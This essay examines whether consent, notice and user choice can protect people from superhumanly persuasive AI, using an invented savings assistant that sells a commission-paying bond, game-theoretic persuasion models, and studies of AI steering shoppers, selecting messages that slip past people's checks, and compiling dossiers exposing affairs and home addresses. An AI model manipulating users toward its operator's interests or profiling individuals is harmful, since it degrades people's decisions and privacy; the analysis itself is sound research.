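# Consent, notice and user choice as protections against superhumanly persuasive AI

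## What do consent, notice and choice protect, and what do they assume?

Consent, notice and user choice are the usual protections against influence that people may not want. Informed consent is permission from a competent person who has been told the relevant facts, understands them and is free to refuse. Notice means telling people something about the influence on them: that the speaker is an AI, whose aims it serves, that it adapts its messages to them, or which tactic it is using. User choice is the power to accept, refuse, change settings or leave. Hospitals rely mainly on consent, and advertising rules rely on notice. Most software offers all three in some form, usually as a tick box, a label and a settings page.

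Consent, notice and choice work by informing people and then leaving the decision to them. They had critics before conversational AI; Solove (2024), for instance, argues that both main forms of consent in privacy law fail. AI adds a harder problem. Chatbots already match or beat professional persuaders in some experiments, and if they keep improving, people may have to decide about an influence they cannot judge. Whether these protections can still protect them depends on what the protections are for and what they require people to do.

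### What consent changes

A visitor who enters a house without permission is trespassing, but the owner's consent makes the same visitor a guest. In *The Moral Magic of Consent*, the legal scholar Heidi Hurd (1996) compared this power to magic because one person creates rights for another merely by deciding to. *The Scope of Consent*, a philosophical survey article, explains more exactly that the owner keeps her right to exclude people but makes a limited exception to it, which removes a reason the visitor had for staying away. The power is also discretionary, so she may use it for good reasons, for bad ones or on a whim. Consent can therefore be valid even when it is foolish, and a bad outcome does not by itself prove that it was invalid.

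The doctrine of consent is most developed in medicine. A surgeon may not perform a substantial operation on a capable adult who refuses it, even if the operation would help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* lists seven reasons for such a rule, of which three bear most on persuasion. One is that it protects patients, who usually know their own good better than the doctor does and care about it more. Another is autonomy, or governing one's own life. When a Jehovah's Witness risks death by refusing a blood transfusion on religious grounds, respecting the refusal does not serve the patient's health, so something else must justify it. The third is non-domination, the idea that nobody should live under another's arbitrary control.

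These reasons depend on the person's judgement to very different degrees. A veto keeps people safe only if they use it well. Non-domination depends less on good judgement, because someone who can refuse and have the refusal respected has some power over the other party, even when the refusal is ill-informed. Similarly, the encyclopedia says that a patient's refusal of medical treatment often counts even when the patient lacks the information or capacity to give valid consent.

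### The elements of informed consent

The standard analysis comes from the bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*. They found wide agreement in the literature on five elements:

1. Disclosure: someone gives the person the relevant facts.
2. Understanding: the person grasps those facts.
3. Voluntariness: the person acts free of control by others.
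4. Competence: the person is able to make this particular decision.
5. Authorisation: the person gives permission. Faden and Beauchamp's list has "consent" here; some writers prefer "decision", and others leave the element out.

Faden and Beauchamp warn against treating the list as a definition, because a physician who undergoes a procedure she already knows well can consent without any disclosure. In their view, consent is an intentional act, done with substantial understanding and without substantial control by others, that authorises a professional to go ahead. Authorising something takes more than going along with it. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal, for example, has not authorised it. A person who authorises something takes on part of the responsibility for it and gives someone else the authority to act.

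*Informed Consent* (Beauchamp and Faden, 1995) distinguishes consent as a person's own authorisation from consent in an institutional sense, which requires only that someone followed the rules. Either can exist without the other. In one of its cases, a nineteen-year-old agrees, after long discussion, to give her injured twin a kidney. Morally, she has authorised the operation, but her state sets the age of consent at twenty-one, so in law she has not consented. Conversely, under a North Carolina statute, a signed form was valid if a reasonable person would have understood it, whether or not the patient did. Doctors often understood consent to require even less. In a 1982 survey the paper recounts, only 26 percent of American physicians explained the term as having anything to do with a patient's permission or agreement.

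Institutions have an excuse for accepting a thin version of consent, because they can check a signature far more easily than a state of mind. Faden and Beauchamp accept that rules must sometimes compromise, but they judge the rules by how well they secure real authorisation. By that standard, a ticked box in an app is weak evidence that the user authorised anything.

### One question about savings

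Suppose a user asks an AI assistant which savings product to buy. The assistant can see their salary, balances and debts. It recommends a bond that locks the money up for five years, and the company behind the assistant earns a commission on each sale. This case is invented but plausible. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports experiments in which AI systems steered shoppers towards sponsored products, mostly without the shoppers noticing.

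Someone first has to tell the user about the commission, the lock-in and the use of their account data. At this stage, the user only has to notice the statement and recognise that it bears on the decision. The company has the harder job, because it can disclose only what it knows, and it may not know why its model uses one line of argument rather than another with this user.

The user must then understand what they have read, including that a five-year term means no access to the money if the car breaks down, and that a commission gives the company a reason to prefer this bond to a better one. Many participants in clinical trials misunderstand statistical risks, or assume that the trial exists to treat them when its purpose is to produce knowledge. Bioethicists call the second error the therapeutic misconception. A saver could similarly assume that a friendly, well-informed assistant is there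 to advise them when its purpose is to sell bonds. Longer disclosures may not help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a form listing every serious risk can become too long to follow.

The user must next judge both the product and the advice, a step the standard list doesn't include as a separate item. Judging the product means deciding whether a five-year bond is right for someone with their income and debts, which they can partly check by comparing its rate with rival ones. Judging the advice means deciding whether the assistant's arguments are as strong as they seem. For that, the user must notice what the assistant stressed and what it left out, and have some idea of what they would have thought without it. A person can understand every sentence of the conversation, including the one about the commission, and still be unable to do this. Beauchamp and Faden come closest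 to the problem when they require that no influences "engineer the outcome" of the agreement. That requirement limits the influences but doesn't specify who should check that it is met.

To choose, the user needs at least one acceptable alternative and enough independence to act on their own judgment, including a decision to wait. An assistant that shows a single product with a large button and hides the rest behind a menu makes the alternatives harder to reach, even though they are still available.

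Finally, the user must be able to withdraw. Participants in medical research may leave a study at any point, and non-domination is one explanation for why even people who agreed freely have that right. To withdraw in the savings case, the user must later suspect that something went wrong, know how to cancel and be able to afford the penalty. They may be able to get the money back and have the company delete their data, but a changed belief is harder to undo. If the assistant convinced them that prudent people lock money away, they will still believe that when they review the purchase, quite possibly with the same assistant's help.

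Every step in the chain depends on competence. Faden and Beauchamp define competence as the ability to perform a task, so anyone told that a person is incompetent should ask, "To do what?" It also comes in degrees, and institutions have to set a threshold. The saver may be perfectly competent to compare two interest rates but much less competent to detect slanted advice. A better persuader can therefore push someone below the threshold for detecting slanted advice without changing that person, because the task has become harder.

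### Four separate agreements

The user in this example may agree to as many as four things, and apps tend to collect them with one tap.

| What the user agrees to | What this permits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The use of their data | The assistant reads salary, balances and debts to answer the question | Whether it may search the same records for signs of worry or weakness |
| Talking to an AI | A machine conducts the conversation | Whose interests the machine serves |
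| Being persuaded | The assistant argues for a product and tries to change the user's mind | Which methods it may use |
| The resulting decision | The company puts the user's money into the bond | Whether the user would have wanted the bond without the persuasion |

*The Scope of Consent* gives the general principle that consenting to one thing is not consenting to another. A woman who lets a man into her home has not thereby let him kiss her, or let anyone else in. Broad permission can still have limits. People who donate tissue to a research biobank can permit studies that nobody has yet designed without permitting the sale of their data or its use by the police.

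Nobody knows everything about what they permit, and valid consent does not require it. The same article describes a patient who lets a clinician take blood, unaware that the syringe comes from Scotland. Her consent holds because the syringe's origin is irrelevant. The article also denies that consent fails whenever a person would have refused had they known more. So the saver's agreement is not void just because they did not foresee how the assistant would argue. The dispute is whether a method of persuasion is an irrelevant detail, like the syringe's origin, or more like an operation the patient did not agree to. For an assistant that sets out rates and risks, the syringe seems the better comparison. But the user opened their records to get a question answered, and an assistant that watches the account for a bad month and makes its pitch then is using them for something else.

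### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is changing what someone believes, wants or does through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. People often ask for it. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), by a team mostly at Google, gives the examples of coaching and weight-management services. It divides persuasion into rational persuasion, which supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. In its account, manipulation is harmful as a process, whatever the outcome, while rational persuasion can do harm only through its results, as when sound advice about diet leads to an eating disorder.

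Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, instead define manipulation as influence that is intentionally hidden. Persuasion, in their terms, means giving people reasons they can "reflect on and evaluate", while coercion leaves a person with only one acceptable option, and the person knows it. In their example, friends parade fine martinis in front of a martini lover who ought not to drink. This is not manipulation, because the temptation is open, even though it leads to a worse choice. Other friends manipulate the drinker by quietly posting articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing the drinker will see them, even though the choice improves. Susser and colleagues argue that once people know someone is trying to influence them, they can weigh that fact along with everything else, and the decision is their own again.

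Whether notice can prevent manipulation depends heavily on which definition of manipulation is right. Suppose the assistant announces that it is about to play on the user's fear of a poor old age, does so, and sells the bond. Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, this is still manipulation if the appeal exploits a bias and degrades the decision. Under Susser and colleagues' definition, it is coercion if the user could not resist, and if they could, they were simply moved by bad reasons. Their view comes close to ruling out manipulation by definition whenever there is notice, and some philosophers reject it for this reason. Anne Barnhill, for example, counts a blatant guilt trip as manipulative.

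Susser and colleagues' own account limits what notice can fix, however. They also treat an influence as hidden when the target does not understand how it works, though they require only a rough understanding. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had asked whether graphic warnings on cigarette packets would need to come with an explanation of how they work psychologically. Susser and colleagues answered that an ordinary smoker can already tell why the pictures are there and more or less how they work. If the persuader were far more skilled than any advertiser, an ordinary person might not be able to tell these things, even with notice.

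Definitions of manipulation that require intent are hard to apply to AI. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) asks whether words like manipulation apply to a system's output when no human means to influence anyone. El-Sayed and colleagues instead define manipulative outputs by their likely effects and the means they use, which makes their definition easier to apply to a chatbot. They concede that manipulation is hard to separate from rational persuasion in practice. A fitness coach may cite good evidence about exercise while shaming the client. Personalisation, the tailoring of a message to its recipient, can also serve either purpose. An adviser can use it to remind an indebted saver of their debts, which is good advice, or to target an anxious saver with scare stories, which are more likely to work on them.

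On their account, sound arguments in a language or jargon that the listener cannot follow do not count as rational persuasion. They call this manipulation masked as rational persuasion. If that is right, the fairness of an argument depends partly on its audience, which matters especially for very capable systems. An assistant could give a valid argument from true premises and still fail the test for rational persuasion because the user had no way to evaluate it.

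### What "superhuman" means

*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), written for the research group Forethought, divides persuasive ability into four tiers, a scale Linch describes as crude. The first tier is the median human. The second is the median professional at their own task, such as a salesperson making a sale or a diplomat in a negotiation. The third is peak human ability, such as Bill Clinton's in a face-to-face political discussion or Zhou Enlai's at diplomacy. The fourth, superhuman persuasion, is meaningfully better than peak human ability on several important dimensions.

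By this standard, a system that beats average people, or even champion debaters, in one kind of test is not yet superhuman. The scale in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) covers deception, building relationships, directing attention and persuading whole populations, as well as argument. The top tier does not require anything like mind control, and Linch explicitly sets aside inputs that would hijack a mind as a software exploit hijacks a program. Linch places mid-2026 systems within the human range.

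Lawmakers and ethicists designed consent, notice and choice for persuaders in the three human tiers. A gifted salesperson can fool many customers, but the customers have the same kind of mind as the salesperson, know roughly what selling is, and can ask a friend who has dealt with similar salespeople. The saver's chain from disclosure to withdrawal takes something like that for granted. It relies on the evaluation assumption, which is that a person who learns of an influence can judge it well enough to accept or resist it.

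## Why would these protections fail against a much better persuader?

The evaluation assumption already fails now and then, because people are tired, rushed or bad at arithmetic. The worry about much better persuaders is that it would fail regularly, and in the persuader's favour. The argument runs in steps, each marked here as conceptual or empirical:

1. Consent, notice and choice keep out unwanted influence only if the person can judge the influence reasonably well. (Conceptual.)
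2. To judge it, the person needs a roughly correct idea of how the persuader chose what to show them and how it is likely to affect them. (Mostly conceptual.)
3. An AI system can predict how a particular person will respond to a message better than that person can. (Empirical.)
4. The system can use those predictions to find messages that get past the person's checks. (Empirical.)
5. The system, or whoever runs it, wants something the person would reject after careful and undisturbed thought. (Empirical, and true of some products but not others.)
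6. Telling the person about the influence does not restore their ability to judge it. (Empirical.)

The weak conclusion is that consent, notice and choice protect people less as persuaders improve. The strong conclusion is that a "yes" eventually shows nothing about what the person wants, and it needs one more empirical premise:

7. The persuader can get a yes about as often from people who would not want the thing as from people who would.

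Invented figures show how much the two conclusions differ. Suppose the savings assistant offers its five-year bond to 200 people, 100 of whom would want it after careful thought. With an ordinary salesperson, 90 of those 100 say yes, and so do 10 of the others. A yes is then good evidence that a person would want the bond after careful thought, because this is true of 90 percent of those who agree. If a better persuader wins over 30 of the others, the share falls to 90 in 120, or 75 percent, so a yes is weaker evidence but still useful. If the persuader wins over 90 of them, the share falls to 50 percent. That is the same as the share among all 200 people, so a yes no longer gives any evidence that the bond suits the person who agreed to it.

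The prediction premise requires only that the system predict a person's responses better than that person can, so it could become true well before AI is superhumanly persuasive, at least for narrow choices such as purchases. But prediction alone is harmless. If someone would respond the same way to every message, a system that knew this would gain nothing from it. The argument therefore needs a separate premise about finding messages that work.

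The premise that the assistant's aims conflict with the saver's matters just as much. If the assistant pursued only what the saver would want on reflection, better prediction would make it a better adviser. But it is hard to say what someone "would want on reflection" if they had never thought about five-year bonds until the assistant mentioned them. Philosophers disagree about this, and the strong conclusion means little for a person who has no view to discover.

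### A judge who knows the prosecutor's plan

Economists have modeled precisely how a persuader can gain by persuading someone who reasons perfectly. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts when the evidence makes guilt at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which witnesses to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but must by law report the full result honestly.

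The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts only the guilty 30 percent if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor can get more convictions than in either case by ordering an investigation that catches every guilty defendant but also implicates many innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A judge who sees a guilty result knows the defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and she convicts. She therefore convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

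The judge gets 70 cases right by convicting 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 innocent ones. She would also have got 70 right by acquitting everybody without hearing any evidence. The investigation has given the prosecutor 60 convictions without making the judge any more accurate.

The judge makes no mistakes. She knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible, and she correctly allows for this. Her knowledge also limits what he can do. Whatever investigation he designs, her estimates of guilt across all possible results must average the 30 percent she started with. If she convicts only when her estimate is at least 50 percent, she can convict at most 60 percent of defendants, because 0.6 times 0.5 is 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the prosecutor couldn't gain more by communicating with the same judge in any other way, even one that let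 him lie or hide results. A superhuman prosecutor would therefore do no better than a competent one, unless he could change what the judge wants or what she believes about the investigation.

A stricter judge would do better still. If she could commit to convicting only when she was at least 90 percent sure of guilt, the prosecutor could win at most 33 convictions in 100 by the same calculation, and would have to order a much more accurate investigation to get even that many. About 97 percent of her verdicts would then be correct. Being hard to convince therefore protects someone who knows where the evidence came from, because the persuader has to supply better evidence.

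Now suppose the judge wrongly believes the test is perfect. The prosecutor can order a test that gives a guilty result for everybody, and she will convict all 100 defendants, though only 30 are guilty. A stricter threshold for conviction no longer helps her, even one of 99 percent, because she takes each result as certain proof.

| What the judge believes about the investigation | Convictions per 100 defendants | Cases she gets right |
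|---|---|---|
| There is no investigation | 0 | 70 |
| Its true design, chosen by the prosecutor | 60 | 70 |
| That it is perfect, when it always gives a guilty result | 100 | 30 |

Both the informed judge and the misinformed one may know that the prosecutor wants a conviction. The informed judge does better only because she also knows how the test works. Notice is therefore useful only if it explains how the persuader selected the evidence, not just that someone is trying to persuade you. A saver who reads "This assistant earns a commission" learns about a motive. To learn about the selection, as the informed judge did, the saver would need a notice such as "This assistant looked at forty comparisons and is showing you the three in which our bond comes out best."

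Early evidence from chatbots fits this. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people they were talking to an AI made no real difference to its influence. Also disclosing the AI's persuasive intent and its instructions cut the effect roughly in half. But more detail does not always help. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels describing a flattering chatbot's behaviour changed what people thought of it but did not reliably make them less likely to follow its advice.

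Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor model assumes that the persuader can't distort or hide a result once he has it, which helps the person being persuaded. They call this assumption strong, but defend it for prosecutors, whom the US Supreme Court requires to hand over material evidence that favours the accused, and for drug trials, whose designs researchers must register in advance. Companies don't register a chatbot's sales pitch in advance. Hiding results doesn't help the persuader against a fully informed and rational judge, but it can help against ordinary customers, who are neither fully informed nor fully rational.

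AI systems can already do some of what the prosecutor does. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used the same theory to build test environments from records of people persuading one another. Leading models used strategies that matched the theory's predictions, and further training made even small models much better at persuading.

### How well people allow for selection

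Real people are somewhere between the two judges. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory game in which a sender saw several pieces of evidence about whether a hidden state was high or low. Each piece was a grade from A to D, and good grades were more common in the high state. The sender could show one or three of them to a receiver, who then guessed how likely the high state was. Senders earned more when the guess was higher. They could not fake grades, but they could choose which to show, and everyone knew how many they had to choose from.

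The receivers understood that selection matters. When a sender had only one grade and it was an A, receivers put the chance of the high state at 82 percent on average. When the sender had picked the A out of fifty grades, they put it at 64 percent. But they didn't discount for it enough. When senders showed three grades out of fifty, receivers lowered their guesses by about 28 points compared with unselected grades of the same quality, while the best response to the senders' actual behavior would have been to lower them by about 43.

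These players had better notice than almost any customer gets. They knew the size of the pool and the sender's motive, and the game was simple enough to learn over repeated rounds. An AI model that can draw on thousands of true facts about savings has a far larger pool than fifty, and the saver doesn't know its size.

The experiment also gives a reason to doubt ordinary disclosure rules. A rule that made senders show three grades would have changed little in the games with a large pool, because senders were already showing their three best. Regulators could ask for more evidence, or for evidence on particular points, but Farina and colleagues warn that such rules can also backfire, for example by overloading people's attention.

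In the game with three grades out of fifty, about 17 percent of senders showed good grades when the state was high but held them back when it was low, apparently because they did not want to mislead anyone. They earned about a fifth less than the senders who always showed their best grades, and their restraint made the evidence more informative for everyone. So some of the protection against human persuaders comes from the persuaders' scruples rather than the judgement of the people being persuaded. A model trained purely to sell bonds would not show this restraint unless somebody trained it to.

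Knowing about each piece of evidence separately may not be enough either. In *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin study a receiver who knows exactly how reliable each source is but wrongly thinks the sources are independent. The sender wants her to be at least two-thirds confident in the wrong one of two answers. The sender can succeed a third of the time with one source, half the time with three secretly coordinated sources, and two-thirds of the time with ten. The success rate approaches 100 percent as the number of sources grows.

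In the case with ten sources, each one is right 60 percent of the time, as the receiver believes. A third of the time, the sender arranges for all ten to give the right answer. The rest of the time, six give the wrong answer and four the right one. The times when all ten are right keep each source's overall record at 60 percent. But when six sources give the wrong answer, a receiver who treats them all as independent ends up about 69 percent sure of it. Levy and colleagues call this a worst case, because their receiver never suspects any coordination. Someone who reads ten product reviews without knowing that one system wrote them all is in a similar position.

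### Picking the message that gets through

The prosecutor gains by designing evidence, but a persuader can also gain by writing many messages and choosing among them. Suppose a person catches 90 percent of manipulative messages, so that one picked at random gets through 10 percent of the time. Now suppose the persuader writes 20 variants, each with an independent 10 percent chance of getting through, and can predict perfectly which ones will. The persuader fails only if the person would catch all 20, which has a probability of 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. The persuader therefore succeeds about 88 percent of the time, even though the person is as good at spotting manipulation as before.

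A persuader that can't predict how the person will react could reach the same 88 percent by sending all 20 messages one after another. But the person would usually catch many of them, and would probably stop listening long before the last. A persuader that can predict avoids this by discarding the messages it expects to fail and sending only one. The person finds nothing wrong with that message and never sees the discarded ones that might have warned them.

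Perfect prediction is a lot to ask, and the advantage shrinks quickly without it. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived a formula for a closely related problem, in which an AI system generates many candidate answers and an unreliable checker has to pick a correct one. In the persuasion case, a "correct" candidate is a message that gets through, and the checker is the persuader's prediction. Let *p* be the share of variants that would get through, *q* the accuracy of the prediction (taken to be the same for good variants and duds) and *N* the number of variants. The predictor approves a share *s* = *qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*) of all variants, and the chance of success is

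(*qp* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

The left-hand factor is the share of approved variants that really do get through. The right-hand factor is the chance that the predictor approves at least one. For a person who catches 90 percent of manipulative messages, the results are:

| Accuracy of the prediction | Success with 20 variants | Success with unlimited variants |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 88% | 100% |
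| 99% | 82% | 92% |
| 95% | 65% | 68% |
| 90% | 49% | 50% |
| 80% | 31% | 31% |
| 50% (guessing) | 10% | 10% |

A predictor that is right 90 percent of the time gives the persuader only about even odds of picking a message that works. Suppose 10 out of 100 variants would succeed. The predictor correctly approves 9 of them, but it also wrongly approves 9 of the 90 that would fail, so half of the approved messages fail. Writing more variants produces more approved messages, but the share that would succeed stays the same, which is why the last column is hardly higher than the middle one at 90 percent accuracy or below. For this kind of selection, the strength of the protections therefore depends much more on how well AI systems can predict individuals than on how much they can write.

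The person's own vigilance still helps. If they catch 99 percent of manipulative messages, a perfect predictor choosing among 20 variants succeeds only 18 percent of the time, and a predictor with 90 percent accuracy succeeds about 7 percent of the time.

Assuming that the variants are independent also overstates the persuader's success. In an example from Iyengar, a small language model solved an average math problem 27 percent of the time. If every problem had been equally hard, it would have had a 96 percent chance of at least one correct answer in ten tries. The real figure was 61 percent, because the model almost always failed on about a third of the problems. People probably vary in the same way. If half of them never fall for any variant and the other half fall for a fifth of them, a random variant still works on 10 percent of people on average. But a persuader that can perfectly predict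 which of 20 variants will work on each person now succeeds 49 percent of the time.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tried something close to this selection method on real people. They trained a model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift a person's political opinion. At every turn, a chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 percentage points to the average shift on a 100-point agreement scale with open-source models, but only 0.6 with the leading commercial models of the time.

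That is far less than the arithmetic might suggest. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' replies may have been too similar, leaving the predictor little to choose from. Their experiment also measured average shifts in opinion, which isn't the same as whether a message overcomes someone's resistance, and the models date from May 2025 or earlier. Still, the experiment directly tested how much control prediction gives, and in that test it gave only a little.

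If the selection method did match the 88 percent figure, the assistant would win over 88 of the 100 savers who don't really want the bond and, presumably, nearly all of the 100 who do, say 99. Only 53 percent of the agreements would then come from people who wanted the bond, which is close to the strong conclusion. But 12 of the 13 people who still refused would really not want it, so a refusal would remain good evidence of what someone wants, even though agreement would be almost worthless as evidence.

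### Asking permission to persuade

Requiring an assistant to ask permission before it recommends anything would probably not protect users from a much better persuader, because the assistant would also control how it asks. It would have to say that it wants to change the user's mind and get their agreement, but it could choose the wording, timing and tone of that request just as it does for a sales pitch. If it can find a pitch that works, it can probably find a request that works. Requiring permission to make the request would create the same problem again, until someone other than the persuader controls how the question is put.

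In the United States, ethics boards must approve in advance a medical study's advertisements and everything researchers present to potential volunteers. In *AI's Ability to Manipulate Decision Making Requires a Moratorium on Its Use* (2023), the law professor Jennifer Bard argued that persuasive AI would make this review impossible, because the material would change with each person and even during a conversation. An AI avatar seeking consent could look and sound like a prominent scientist to one volunteer and a film star to another, or take on the features of the volunteer or someone they trust. Bard called for a ban on using persuasive AI to obtain consent for research until people know more about how to reduce the danger.

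Research on human volunteers is a good test of the regress because its rules are unusually strict. US rules forbid undue influence on a volunteer's decision, and volunteers can't waive that protection. The pressure to recruit is also strong. Bard quotes a researcher who calls recruitment the main bottleneck in drug development, and notes that contractors were already advertising AI to speed it up, particularly among under-represented groups. Bard thinks low enrolment among Black Americans may reflect justified distrust. The federal rules date back to the exposure of the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service deceived Black men with syphilis. An AI system that was very good at overcoming distrust would overcome it whether or not it was justified.

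Bard argues from precaution, and her article does not describe a trial in which an AI system corrupted anyone's consent. Its main experimental example is a 2022 program that, over a series of interactions, steered people towards a choice the researchers had picked in advance. The claim that review becomes impossible is also slightly overstated. A board could approve a fixed script and let software read it aloud, which would end the regress but remove most of the software's appeal to recruiters. It could also test an adaptive system on hundreds of simulated volunteers and read the transcripts, but that would help only if board members could recognise undue influence, so it would depend on the evaluation assumption again, now applied to the board.

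The board would still have some advantages over a lone volunteer. It has more time and nothing to gain from the trial, and it could compare enrolment rates between people who talk to the adaptive system and people who read a plain leaflet. A large gap would be suspicious even if nothing in the transcripts looked wrong, but it would not be proof, because a system that adapts its explanations could also raise enrolment by clearing up real misunderstandings. Bard concedes that the line between selling a study and informing people about it has always been hard to draw. Anyone writing a ban on persuasive AI would have to draw that line too, or the ban would also forbid software that merely answers volunteers' questions.

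### Approving afterwards

Asking people to judge the influence afterwards, when they can see how things turned out, instead of relying on permission in advance, runs into a second regress. A saver whom the assistant has taught that prudent people lock their money away will judge the purchase by the assistant's standards, and so approve of having been persuaded. Asking whether they approve of their own approval would not help, since they would apply the same standards again. Linch raises a version of this worry on a larger scale, that AI persuasion could entrench preferences people would not have reached through a better process of reflection.

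Later approval can't always be worthless, or nobody could meaningfully endorse their own education. A student who comes to love opera after taking a course on it judges the course by tastes that the course produced, yet most people would still call the course a success. The student's approval seems to count for more than the saver's, probably in part because the teacher would not have been equally pleased to produce a hatred of opera, whereas the assistant would have recommended whichever product paid the commission. If a persuader could just as easily have produced the opposite approval, we have little reason to trust the approval we see.

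Researchers could test whether savers approve of a choice because they were steered towards it. They could randomly steer half of a group towards bond A and the other half towards bond B, and later ask everyone which bond is better for them. If most people in each half prefer the bond they were steered to, the steering is shaping their approval. A single saver can't run this test because they can't see which bond they would have preferred if they had been steered the other way.

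The limited evidence is hard to interpret. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, sales of the promoted products fell by only about 5 percentage points when the researchers told people afterwards what had happened. Most buyers may have liked what they had bought, or the persuasion may have lasted, and we can't tell which from a debriefing alone.

The two regresses can also reinforce each other over time. In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) describe an "autonomy trap", in which a free act of consent reduces the person's freedom later. Their examples mostly concern data, such as when someone lets a company collect their financial history and a lending algorithm later uses it to restrict the credit or housing they can get. In the savings case, the assistant can also use the account records to predict the user and word its next request for permission accordingly.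 The user will judge that request partly by what they learned from the assistant's earlier advice.

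## Can AI systems know people better than people know themselves?

The argument against consent, notice and choice needs an AI system that can predict how a particular person will respond to a message better than that person can. Most research on how well AI knows people measures something else. It covers four abilities, and the savings assistant could have some of them without the others:

- Inferring hidden facts: the assistant works out from the account records that the user is getting divorced.
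- Predicting answers: it can fill in a questionnaire about financial risk as the user would.
- Predicting behaviour: it can tell whether the user will cancel the bond within a year.
- Predicting persuasion: it can tell which of two pitches would make this user buy a bond they would otherwise turn down.

The assistant gains direct power over a user only by predicting what will persuade them. Information about a user's divorce helps it sell them a bond only if it can also predict what people going through a divorce respond to.

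To show that a system knows something better than the person does, researchers also need a record of the truth that doesn't come from the person. Several of the best-known studies instead scored the system against what people said about themselves. This made the person right by definition, so the system could at best match them.

### The limits of self-knowledge

People are often wrong about why they chose something. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Forty percent preferred the pair on the far right, and 12 percent preferred the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain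 their choices mostly by applying common-sense theories about what usually causes such choices, which an onlooker could do equally well.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that this test was unfair, because the effect of position shows up only when someone compares many shoppers, and each shopper knew only about their own choice. The objection has some force. If position had made no difference, about 25 percent would have picked the right-hand pair anyway, so many of the 40 percent who picked it may have been correct that its position hadn't swayed them, even though they were wrong that it was better made.

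The shoppers did not know what had influenced them, and a user needs that kind of knowledge to judge an assistant's advice. People know other things about themselves quite well. In *Who Knows What About a Person?*, Simine Vazire (2010) had students, their friends and strangers rate the students' personalities, then compared the ratings with the students' performance in laboratory tests. The students were the best judges of their own anxiety, while their friends were better judges of their intelligence and creativity. All three groups judged talkativeness about equally well. Vazire's explanation is that people have private evidence about their feelings but are biased about traits they badly want to have. A saver probably knows better than any assistant how much debt worries them, but may be a poor judge of how good they are with money.

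People also predict their own behaviour badly when the flattering answer is wrong. Nicholas Epley and David Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, asked students before a charity flower sale whether they would buy a flower. Eighty-three percent said they would, and they expected 56 percent of their fellow students to buy one. Only 43 percent did. At most 60 percent of the students' predictions about themselves could have been right, even if every buyer had predicted buying. Someone who had never met them could have got 57 percent right by predicting that nobody would buy.

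### Finding out what people hide

AI systems are now very good at finding facts about individuals. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, built an agent that compiles a dossier on a named person from public online sources. One volunteer's dossier gave the dates of two overlapping relationships, which revealed an affair he thought he had hidden well. For another, the agent worked out a home address from the family's email domain, which combined the street name's initials with the house number.

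*Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the study, compares the agent with three professional investigators. They all tried to answer 88 questions about the families, relationships and homes of seven volunteers. The investigators, who could use their usual paid databases and AI tools, got 55 percent right in about four hours, for an average of $284 per volunteer. The agent matched that score for $16 and reached 78 percent with a budget of about $70. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the investigators, who could not interview witnesses or visit places as they normally would.

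The full dossiers cost about $100 each. The 89 volunteers who reviewed theirs in full gave them an average accuracy rating of 8.2 out of 10, though almost all found at least one mistake. In one dossier, the agent mistook a family cat's Facebook page for that of the volunteer's sister. A closer check of 20 dossiers found that about 3 percent of the statements were false.

Editing their profiles may not give people much control over what companies know about them. 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese technology column, describes a small trial in which researchers planted false clues about one volunteer. They thanked an invented girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements, changed his birth year and home town on social media, and altered the dates of his internships. The AI agent noted in its dossier that the target seemed to be deliberately blurring his trail. Only the clue about the girlfriend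 took much effort to deal with, and it used just 5 percent more of the agent's budget. A test on one volunteer proves little, however.

All of this concerns what others can find out. The agent outperformed the investigators, but it did not know the volunteers better than they knew themselves, because they already knew about their affairs and addresses. The volunteers were relying, probably without thinking about it, on nobody going to the trouble of finding these things out, and the agent weakened that protection. Such an agent also makes it harder to give informed consent to the use of data, because a user who lets an assistant read their email address is unlikely to expect it to reveal where they live.

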